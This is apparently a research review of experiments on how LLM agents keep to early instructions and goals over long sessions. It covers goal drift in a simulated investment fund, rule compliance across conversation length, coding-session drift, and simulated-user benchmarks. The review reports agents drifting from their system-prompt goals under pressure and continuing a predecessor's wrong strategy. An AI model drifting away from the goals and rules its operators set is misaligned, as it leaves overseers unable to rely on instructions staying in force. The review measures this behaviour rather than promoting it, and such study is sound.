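These experiments differ from ordinary agent work mainly because an agent can usually check what it has done, for example by running tests, and try again. In the running-total task, nothing happens when a total is wrong, and a single mistake fails the whole attempt. The score for individual turns doesn't reward recovery either, because as defined it would count a model as wrong if it noticed an old mistake and restored the correct total.

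Asking a model to check its own work is a poor substitute for testing that work. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context and their performance then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), which tested written-out arithmetic procedures, models also rarely reached the right answer after first giving a wrong one. Their accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps.

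Mittal's fourth task did involve tools. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each node to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links but only 13% with 16, whereas a constant error rate per link would have given it about 76%.

Some of these failures had little to do with following the chain. In the study, 21% of runs included a reply that the software couldn't interpret as a valid action, and such replies were more common in longer runs. Mittal's forecasts for real work, such as 42% success at eight steps, are also unreliable. They supposedly follow from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but that would give only about 2% success at eight steps (0.61⁸).

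More realistic tasks are hard to lengthen without making them harder in other ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, extended web, database, operating-system and robot tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents did worse on the longer versions, and more of their failures involved bad planning or forgotten information. But the extra steps often brought new conditions and goals, so the agents also had more to plan.

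Newer models may also behave differently. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested could add no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. None of the models they tested, here or in the planted-mistake experiment, is newer than 2025.

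Two studies tested models from 2026. Islam and colleagues included Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 in their tests of long chains and irrelevant rules. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 long web tasks. The agent fully completed 44.5% of them with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200, and its progress per step was about the same under both limits. The extra steps gave it time to finish, whereas in the running-total task each extra step is another chance to fail. Neither study planted mistakes in the history, so neither shows whether models from 2026 still become less accurate after seeing their own errors.

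## Experiments on whether agents keep to an early instruction

An agent can carry out every step of a task correctly and still break a rule given at the start of the session. To measure this, experimenters give an agent an instruction, test its compliance at intervals during the session, and compare the results with those from a fresh session that has the same instruction and test but no history. The test question and its answer would become part of the history, so some experimenters ask the question in a copy of the session and then discard the copy, as in *ContextEcho*.

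### Early evidence from chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction in its system prompt, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful. For each round, the researchers then replaced the message to one chatbot with a fixed test question and had that chatbot answer again. A short program scored each answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French.

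Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less and less during the eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages.

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention. For each token it writes, a model spreads a total weight of one over all the earlier text. They found that the share going to the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Simple dilution does not explain this pattern, because if the model spread its attention evenly over a growing text, the share would fall with every token, regardless of where turns began or ended.

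They proposed that this attention decay causes drift, but called it a hypothesis because they had only seen the two occur together. The published attention curves also come from a single component of LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested agents that use tools to manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owns. Each quarter the agent receives new prices and buys or sells stocks. One group of stocks is good for profit and the other for reducing emissions, so every purchase serves one goal at the expense of the other.

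In one version, the agent works under pressure for 30 quarters. News articles describe rivals doing better, stakeholders email complaints about the fund's direction, and unrelated technical questions distract the agent. If the agent gives in, further articles praise its new strategy. No message directly tells it to change its goal.

In another version, the system prompt tells the agent to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then return to its main one. For example, it might have to seek profit until the fund reaches a certain size, and notice for itself when that happens. The temporary phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers score the 10 quarters after it. They also ran this version with pressure during those 10 quarters.

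They compared each run with a baseline run in which the agent had the same goal and no pressure, and calculated two scores:

drift through action = goal-aligned share of the budget in the baseline − the same share in the test

drift through inaction = share of the final portfolio left in the wrong stocks in the test − the same share in the baseline

Negative values count as zero. An agent that invests 90% of its budget according to its goal in the baseline and 65% under pressure has an action score of 0.25. The inaction score applies only after a temporary phase and identifies agents that buy the right stocks but don't sell the wrong ones.

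The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. Under pressure, with a prompt that simply stated the goal, action scores reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one, significantly reduced drift in every model. Some of the drift under the simpler prompt may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A fund manager whose stakeholders object to pollution could reasonably consider their views unless told not to.

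The stronger prompt was not enough to prevent drift after a temporary phase. Drift generally grew with the length of the phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, but its score for drift through inaction was 0.72 with pressure and a phase of 64 quarters, or about 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at undoing what they had done in the temporary phase than at making the right new purchases.

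Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an even more explicit prompt. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had a newer model take over, with the whole history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. All the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might have given different results. In a second simulation, where the agent had to rank emergency-room patients by whether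 they had insurance, only Qwen3 drifted notably after taking over.

### Compliance by conversation length

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested whether four older open models followed rules that a program can check, such as starting every reply with a certain word or never using a certain word. They used 28 rules and 10 test questions per rule, for 280 tests at each conversation length.

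One experiment used a prewritten history in which every reply obeyed the rule until five turns before the end, where one planted reply broke it. The model then answered the remaining turns itself. In some runs, the user repeated the rule whenever the model had just broken it. The table shows how often the model's last answer obeyed the rule.

| Model and rules | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
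| Gemma 2 27B, all rules | 74% | 34% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B, style rules only | 84% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 27B, security and alignment rules only | 65% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B, all rules, with reminders | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| Gemma 7B, all rules | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma 7B, all rules, with reminders | 65% | 64% | 61% |

In longer conversations, Gemma 2 27B almost completely stopped following style rules, but its compliance with the other rules fell much less. Most of those other rules are prohibitions, which a model will often obey by accident after losing track of them. For example, a reply about the planets is unlikely to contain the word "bomb", even if the model ignores the rule against it. The theatre developer's package rule is also a prohibition, so an agent could lose track of it long before a request revealed this.

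The 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, so drift can occur with far less text than a long coding session contains. Newer benchmarks also show a decline. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) took constraints from real conversations and tested whether models followed them in long simulated ones. Accuracy fell consistently as the conversation grew, by more than 11% in some cases, even when the model had only one constraint to follow.

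### Long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* uses 57 recorded sessions of real work in Claude Code and Codex instead of artificial conversations. Its test questions are about the model itself, such as what its favourite programming language is. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it keeps to the reserved manner of a standard assistant. The paper compares these scores with scores after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure, so a difference reflects the content of the session and not its length.

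The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps. Seventeen of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In an extension from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. However, the average gap in this larger test was only 0.165 points, and scores from five judge models differed on whether it was above or below zero.

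These results are about manner, and an agent that says it loves Python may still obey every rule. *ContextEcho* also tests obedience by asking for a single command with no introduction or formatting. The four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke this instruction more often after the real session. But the instruction comes with the test question at the end of the history, so breaking it is not drift from an early instruction.

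### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They measure how far a model's predictions are from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation and the original goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y)),

where q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference give to each possible next token y. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

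They describe the change from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

In this equation, g is the systematic change in divergence, which depends on its current level, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. They estimated the level at which divergence settles by fitting a straight line to the changes, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ. The expected change is zero when D = −a/b, which they call the equilibrium. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4.

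These estimates come from a task in which the model repeatedly rewrites a passage as three formal bullet points, while the user asks for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. Divergence fluctuated over eight turns without a lasting rise. Reminders of the original rules lowered the estimated equilibrium for LLaMA 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for the 70B version rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

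The second task uses customer-service conversations from τ-bench, with the tested models playing the customer. Reminders of the customer's goal at turns four and seven reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model rated how well the replies fitted the goal at 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 without the reminders and 3.3 to 3.4 with them.

The fitted equation is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back towards its goal. If divergence just varied randomly around a fixed average, b would be about −1, and the estimates for the 70B model are −1.05 and −1.01. For the 8B model with reminders, b is −2.44. When b is below −2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so divergence doesn't settle at a stable level.

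The measure also counts a lasting difference in wording between two models as divergence even if both obey the goal, and it doesn't change if both drift in the same direction. The paper gives conflicting figures for how stable the reference is. The text gives GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05, but the fitted equilibrium without reminders is 1.8.

The disagreement with the other studies is smaller than it looks, because they mostly measure different things. Li and colleagues and Robinette and colleagues check specific rules, Arike and colleagues check investments, *ContextEcho* checks manner, and Dongre and colleagues check similarity to another model. Drift can also be serious even when it levels off, as when Gemma 2 27B's compliance with style rules levelled off at 2%. Compliance cannot fall below zero, so any decline has to stop somewhere, and users need to know at what level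 and how soon.

It is still unclear how well coding agents keep to an early instruction. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) mentions a curve from informal blog posts in which compliance collapses between turns 5 and 20, but that curve was only illustrative. Differences between models matter more than any general curve. Newer models kept to their goal under pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift, although many of them failed to do so after inheriting GPT-4o mini's history.

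### Four proposed causes

The best-supported explanation for drift is that models imitate recent text. Robinette and colleagues compared histories of the same length in which the earlier replies either all followed the rule or all broke it. All four models followed the rule much more often after the compliant replies. The two smaller models usually followed it even when the researchers removed the rule and left only the compliant replies.

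Arike and colleagues found the same kind of influence in their agents. When they emptied the context after the temporary phase but kept the portfolio and the system prompt, drift no longer grew with the length of the phase. In another test, they replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with a meaningless sentence, and drift scores rose with the number of replacements. They consider this test only suggestive, since most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. An agent that repeats the meaningless sentence also can't use the trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing the wrong goal.

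In the takeover experiment, some newer models imitated rule violations. Planted mistakes had a similar effect in the running-total task, where models imitated wrong answers.

But imitation explains why an agent repeats a breach better than it explains the first one. An agent that copied only its own past behaviour would keep obeying a rule it had always obeyed. Gemma 2 27B complied far less often in the 25-turn test, where its history contained 19 obedient replies, than in the 10-turn test, where it contained four. In the theatre session, imitation cannot explain why the agent broke the rule with the PDF package, because it had followed the rule until then. Imitation could have contributed to the later breach with the font package.

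An agent might first break an instruction because it pays less attention to distant text, but this is still a conjecture. Researchers have shown that attention affects compliance. Li and colleagues raised the share of attention on the system prompt from π to πᵏ, with k below 1 (if k were 0.5, a 10% share would become 32%). Compliance improved, but performance on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. Robinette and colleagues used a similar method, which raised Gemma 2 27B's average compliance from 46% to 83% but lowered Gemma 7B's from 57% to 41%. These results don't confirm the conjecture, because forcing a model to attend to a rule could help even if lost attention didn't cause the original breach.

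Arike and colleagues tested the effect of distance directly by replacing the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than after a real phase of the same length, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score. This is good evidence against distance in tokens as the main cause of drift in their simulation. It is weaker evidence against attention decay, because Li and colleagues saw attention drop between turns and the filler was a single message. A model may also break a rule that it still has access to. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) argues that a model can recall a constraint without complying with it.

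*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In one example, an agent identifies the actress it needs in its first search and then runs three more searches about the same film. In another, an agent that checks answers keeps rejecting good ones. Both examples fit the definition, but they do not show that a subgoal caused the behaviour. The search agent may have failed to recognise that it had enough information.

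The temporary phase in the investment simulation comes closer to testing whether a subgoal displaces the original goal, because drift grew the longer agents spent on the subgoal. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goal after a phase without pressure, those that got it wrong nearly always described a mixture of the two goals. But a long phase also fills the context with actions that serve the subgoal, so the experiment cannot distinguish displacement from imitation of those actions. In Menon and colleagues' version, newer models usually recognised that the phase had ended. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, many put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, so they don't seem to have lost the original goal. It therefore remains a conjecture that displacement by a subgoal is a separate cause of drift.

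There is even less evidence that agents drift from instructions because training rewards finishing a task more than keeping to rules. Menon and colleagues suggest that models ignore system prompts because training makes them try to help the user, but also that the models may have recognised they were being tested. While designing their experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked better when it appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. Neither group compared models with different training.

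Li and colleagues blame a different feature of training: models learn from single exchanges and then have to handle long conversations. *DIAL* (2026), which describes a method for controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, offers some support for this. With the method, scores in turns 2 to 10 of a conversation were 0.65 points lower than scores for the same requests in fresh sessions. Adding unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples reduced the drift. However, with a variant of the method and the same additional training, the model still stopped following the instruction from the second turn onwards if the user gave it only once.

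That experiment changed the length of the training conversations but not what the training rewarded. To test the effect of the reward, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, penalise only one for breaking rules, and compare how their compliance changes during a session.

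## Experiments with scripted and simulated users

In the experiments on early instructions, the user gave an instruction once and never changed it. Real users also reveal what they want gradually, change their minds and complain about faults. To compare agents under those conditions, experimenters need a user who behaves consistently over thousands of runs. They either write the user's messages in advance or have a language model play the user.

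### Requests that arrive in pieces

For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

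One experiment tested 15 models on 600 requests, running each request ten times per model. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising. Splitting a request across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. When the same pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording done to split the requests explains little of the loss. The scoring favoured the split version, because a conversation counted as a success if any answer along the way was correct.

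Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each request to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. They concluded that the models had mainly become less consistent.

That conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. In four of the six tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so each run scores 100 or 0. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only three, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability rises to 100. A fall in the success rate from 100% to 30% therefore counts entirely as increased unreliability. The results do show that the models could still solve most of the split requests some of the time.

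The best models in that study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. The average loss was 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. In 977 of 2,989 cases, or about a third, a model did clearly worse when the request was split into pieces. This count leaves out cases where the model did better, so it isn't a net loss. Models that scored higher on complete requests did not reliably handle split ones better.

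A related test suggests more progress, at least on easy problems. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used maths problems from the same source as the original study. GPT 5.5 solved 99% of them from a single message and 96% when the user added details in two later messages. In the original study, GPT-4o dropped from 94% to 68%. That study split each request into more pieces, which makes the comparison unfair to GPT-4o, though Laban and colleagues found in a smaller experiment that two pieces were enough to make GPT-4o unreliable.

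### Requests that change

Tack and colleagues also had the user revise details and switch tasks. They worked backwards from a benchmark problem, so that the final request was the original problem and the original grader could score the answer. For a revision, the user gave a wrong value and corrected it later. For a switch, the user first asked for something related, such as finding a restaurant before booking it. The table gives GPT 5.5's success rates.

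| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything in one message | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Adds details in two later messages | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Revises details twice | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switches task twice | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Does all of these, twice each | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revisions lowered this model's scores very little. Switching tasks lowered them most in maths and database queries, and details given late lowered them most in web search. The coding column covers only 50 problems, so a difference of four points is two problems.

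Three other models, including GPT 5.1, solved none of the coding problems when the user did all three things. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through the code. Those zero scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the agents understood what the user wanted.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger losses with IntentFlux, the benchmark they used to study changed instructions. It treats a request as a list of goals that the user can add, delete or replace during the dialogue. The benchmark has the user give two kinds of information that later become outdated. A "variant" is a value that the user later replaces, for example by asking for American dates and then for European ones. A "decoy" is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws.

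Suppose the theatre developer asks the agent to leave cancelled bookings out of the export, and then changes her mind. Zhang and colleagues would keep the retracted request as a decoy only if obeying it changed the grade. The agent would then fail if it still left out the cancelled bookings, but not if it only mentioned the old request.

They first checked whether more outdated information made the dialogues harder. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on 627 tasks, the mean score was 0.476 in the easy dialogues and 0.384 in the hard ones. The hard dialogues were also much longer, at 37 turns on average compared with 13, so the drop reflects both length and outdated information. The drop was largest in one set of coding problems, from 0.582 to 0.273, while scores for calling software tools rose slightly.

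They then gave eight models the same 125 tasks as single messages and as dialogues, and counted fully correct answers. The models got 58% to 64% of the tasks fully right from single messages, 29% to 45% after easy dialogues and 18% to 26% after hard ones. Every model's drop was statistically significant at every level of difficulty. Qwen3.6 Plus scored highest on single messages and easy dialogues, but second lowest on hard ones.

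These percentages understate the drop, because captions and summaries almost never get full marks. Only 83 of the 125 tasks belonged to types that Gemini 3.5 Flash ever got fully right. Of those 83, it solved 79 from a single message and 33 after a hard dialogue.

Changes to the request did much more damage in IntentFlux than in the tests by Tack and colleagues, and one likely reason is that its dialogues were longer. Two revisions took three turns in their test, while even the easy IntentFlux dialogues averaged 13 turns and mixed revisions with new and withdrawn goals. Zhang and colleagues' control with neutral confirmations shows that extra turns alone usually do little harm. The exception was maths, where Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the control and was no lower in the dialogues with revisions.

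### Why restating the final request is only a partial repair

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-122B did worse in dialogues only because it lost track of the current request. Its mean score was 0.778 from a single message and 0.367 after a dialogue. Adding the true final request to the end of the same dialogue raised the score to 0.549, recovering 44% of the loss. If losing track of the request were the only cause, the score should have recovered fully.

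Similarly, repeating the request recovered only part of the lost performance in two other experiments. In Laban and colleagues' study, GPT-4o averaged 93% when it got the complete request in one message and 59% when the request was split across several. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised the average to 77%. In Tack and colleagues' study, GPT 5.5 scored 65% on database queries after task switches and 75% when the full request was restated in every turn, compared with 80% when it got the request in a single message.

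The rest of the loss must be related to the old dialogue, which was still in the context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model draws conclusions from a request and keeps relying on them after the user withdraws it. In the theatre example, the agent might have designed the whole export around current bookings only, and telling it to include cancelled ones doesn't undo that design. Some errors were simpler. In tasks that involved calling software tools, models often put a new value in the wrong place.

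Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. They replayed the user's messages from finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was about 0.07 whether the replacement text was short or as long as the original, so the gain did not come from shortening the context.

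They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the final answer. That figure probably overstates the harm done by single replies, because each conversation had about six replacements. Some new answers would have been better by luck, since Laban and colleagues found that results varied considerably between runs even at the least random setting.

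Zhang and colleagues' repair method, StateForge, is meant to keep outdated requests from influencing the answer. After each user message, a separate model updates a list of current requirements, deleting withdrawn requirements and any conclusions that depended on them. The scaffold then inserts this list before the user's latest message. A final check on the output format can make the model answer again.

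StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing scaffolds that summarise or compact the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, perhaps because a summary can contain both the old request and the new one. But in a second comparison, with the same limits on model calls and text for every method, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no evidence yet that the structured list works better than a recap.

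The size of the loss in IntentFlux is also uncertain. For Qwen3.5-122B alone, the mean scores after dialogues were 0.240, 0.367 and 0.469 in different comparisons, and differences in difficulty don't fully explain the spread. The loss was smaller in a separate test where the agent used tools to handle deliveries and bookings. The partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594, and the share of fully correct results stayed at 19%. Restating the final request at the end eliminated the loss in this test.

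### Simulated users who correct the agent

The users in these dialogues change their requests according to a plan, regardless of how well the agent works. To study corrections, experimenters need a user who checks the work and objects when something is wrong.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built such users from recorded coding sessions. Fixed rules first narrowed 11,260 sessions to those with several user messages, real code changes and an identifiable public project. A language model then rejected sessions that depended on things such as private passwords or live services. For each remaining session, an agent restored the project to its state at the start of the session, wrote tests, and wrote instructions for a simulated user. Only 109 sessions, about 1% of the original set, became tasks.

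A new agent receives the real user's opening request. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user sees a summary of what the agent did and either stays silent, which is the default, or sends a message. The simulated user can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell it to look at something outside the project. The simulated user's instructions list what the real user wanted and the circumstances in which they spoke up, in the original order. Wu and colleagues checked how closely the simulated user followed these instructions with seven agents. Its messages covered just under three-quarters of the original requests, and roughly two-thirds of its guidance stayed within the scope of those requests.

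A language model labels every message from the simulated user, and the correction score for a run is

correction score = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges.

A correction, which says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, counts as 1. A nudge, which only hints at this, for example with a sceptical question, counts as 0.2. New requirements and neutral questions count as 0. The theatre developer's session would score 2, for her two complaints about packages. If she had also asked "Are you sure the date filter works?", it would score 2.2. Wu and colleagues chose the 0.2 weight by judgement, so it is not an estimate of how much a nudge burdens the user.

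Each agent ran twice per task in the same scaffold. A run succeeded if it met at least 85% of a fixed list of goals, weighted by importance.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^2 | Correction score per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
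| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Even the code from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining a change to the user, cannot show up in code.

Stronger models had lower correction scores overall, with a correlation of −0.92 between pass@1 and the correction score. But this pattern comes from the best model and the two weakest. Among the four in the middle, the two GLM models succeeded less often than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and had slightly lower correction scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stronger agent needs less pushback to reach the same outcome, but the outcomes weren't the same, since MiniMax-2.7 received the most corrections and still failed most often. Testing their claim would require comparing correction scores among successful runs.

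### A user who holds back requirements

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 benchmark coding tasks with complete instructions instead of recorded sessions, and gives the instructions to a simulated user. This user opens with a vague request, looks through the agent's code after each turn, and reveals the requirements one at a time along with complaints about the work. It writes like the most common type of user in *SWE-chat*, an experienced developer who sends short, picky messages.

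The tasks and tests are the same as in the original benchmarks, so the results show how this kind of interaction affects performance and cost. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks from complete instructions and 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, took almost four times as many steps, and cost $9.84 per attempt instead of $2.78. The weaker Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to about 19%.

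Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were technical bugs, and another third were requirements that the user had stated but the agent never carried out. Another 12% were requirements that the simulated user had failed to mention, which no agent could have met.

Most of the loss remained when the simulated user was neutral rather than picky. This user gave the requirements when asked, but GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of tasks, about 20 percentage points below their results with complete instructions.

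The ranking of agents can depend on which model plays the user. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. When GPT 5.5 played the user, Claude Opus 4.8 did better, solving 30.7% to GPT 5.5's 24.0%. With 75 tasks per run, these differences could be due to chance, but the two simulated users clearly behaved differently. With GPT 5.5 as the agent, the user played by GPT 5.5 sent 13 messages per session and made 120 tool calls to inspect the code, while the user played by Claude Opus 4.7 sent seven messages and made 24 tool calls.

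SWE-Interact has no correction score, and its message counts cannot replace one, because a single message often combines a complaint with a new requirement.

### Letting the user respond to a different agent

Corrections from a recorded session may not fit what a new agent does. If the real user complained that the agent had saved its changes to the project's history too early, the complaint doesn't apply to an agent that waited. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore bases its simulated user on the reasons behind the recorded messages.

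Language models work out from each session what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise or drop it. During a replay, the simulated user checks the new agent's work against these criteria after every turn. It then decides what to say and writes it in the recorded user's style, copying habits such as message length and punctuation.

Kim and colleagues score an agent by the share of goals it meets, adjusted for the number of messages the user had to send:

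score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1).

Neither message count includes the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after three messages, when the real user sent five, scores 80 × (5 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 120.

They tested five newer models on 58 tasks, and the better agents did not consistently need less input. Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the goals with an average of 6.4 user messages. GPT-6 Luna met the fewest goals, 57.9%, but needed the fewest messages, 6.2. Kimi K3 met 58.7% and needed the most, 7.1. These counts include new requests as well as corrections, so they neither contradict nor support the SWE-Together result.

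GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened during the session, but fourth on tasks where some did. Each model attempted each task only once, and the second group had 23 tasks, so the result needs repeating. The overall ranking matched a public ranking based on real users' sessions more closely than SWE-Together's did, but with five models the difference is one pair in a different order.

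### Do simulated users behave like people?

Validation studies have reached very different results on how lifelike these simulated users are. Wu and colleagues asked four people to compare pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with SWE-Together's simulated user, and pick the real one. In 312 judgements, they picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on whole sessions with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. For SWE-Together's simulated user, the judge's result was 48 points from guessing, so it presumably identified the real user about 98% of the time. For their own simulated user, the figure was about 75%.

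The two tests used different agents and different models to play the user, so the judges did not see the same sessions. Even so, the second result shows that a simulated user who can fool people may still behave recognisably differently from a real one.

A more useful test is whether a better agent scores higher with the simulated user. Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of Claude Code, one instructed to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. With a faithful simulated user, the second version should meet more goals, need fewer messages, or both. Counting ties as half, it scored better in 66% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's user, 56% with SWE-Together's and 51% with SWE-Interact's. The last two figures were not significantly different from chance.

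This weakens the correction scores in SWE-Together. If its simulated user barely distinguishes between an agent that repeats the original faults and one that avoids them, some of the user's corrections may come from the recording and not from the new agent's work. That could explain why even the best agent scored well above 1 and the scores in the middle of the table were so close. But Kim and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and they ran SWE-Interact's user without its tools for inspecting code.

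The researchers also checked the replays for four kinds of error. The table shows the share of replays in which each simulated user made each error at least once. A language model labelled the errors, and its labels agreed substantially with one researcher's on a sample.

| Error | SWE-Together | SWE-Interact | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something earlier than the real user did | 13% | 53% | 33% |
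| Asks for work the real user never wanted | 45% | 70% | 52% |
| Lets the agent carry on where the real user stepped in | 96% | 3% | 6% |
| Leaves out a request that still applies | 35% | 24% | 21% |

SWE-Together's user was usually too passive, because often none of its recorded messages fit the new situation. The other two users more often demanded extra work, such as another round of checks.

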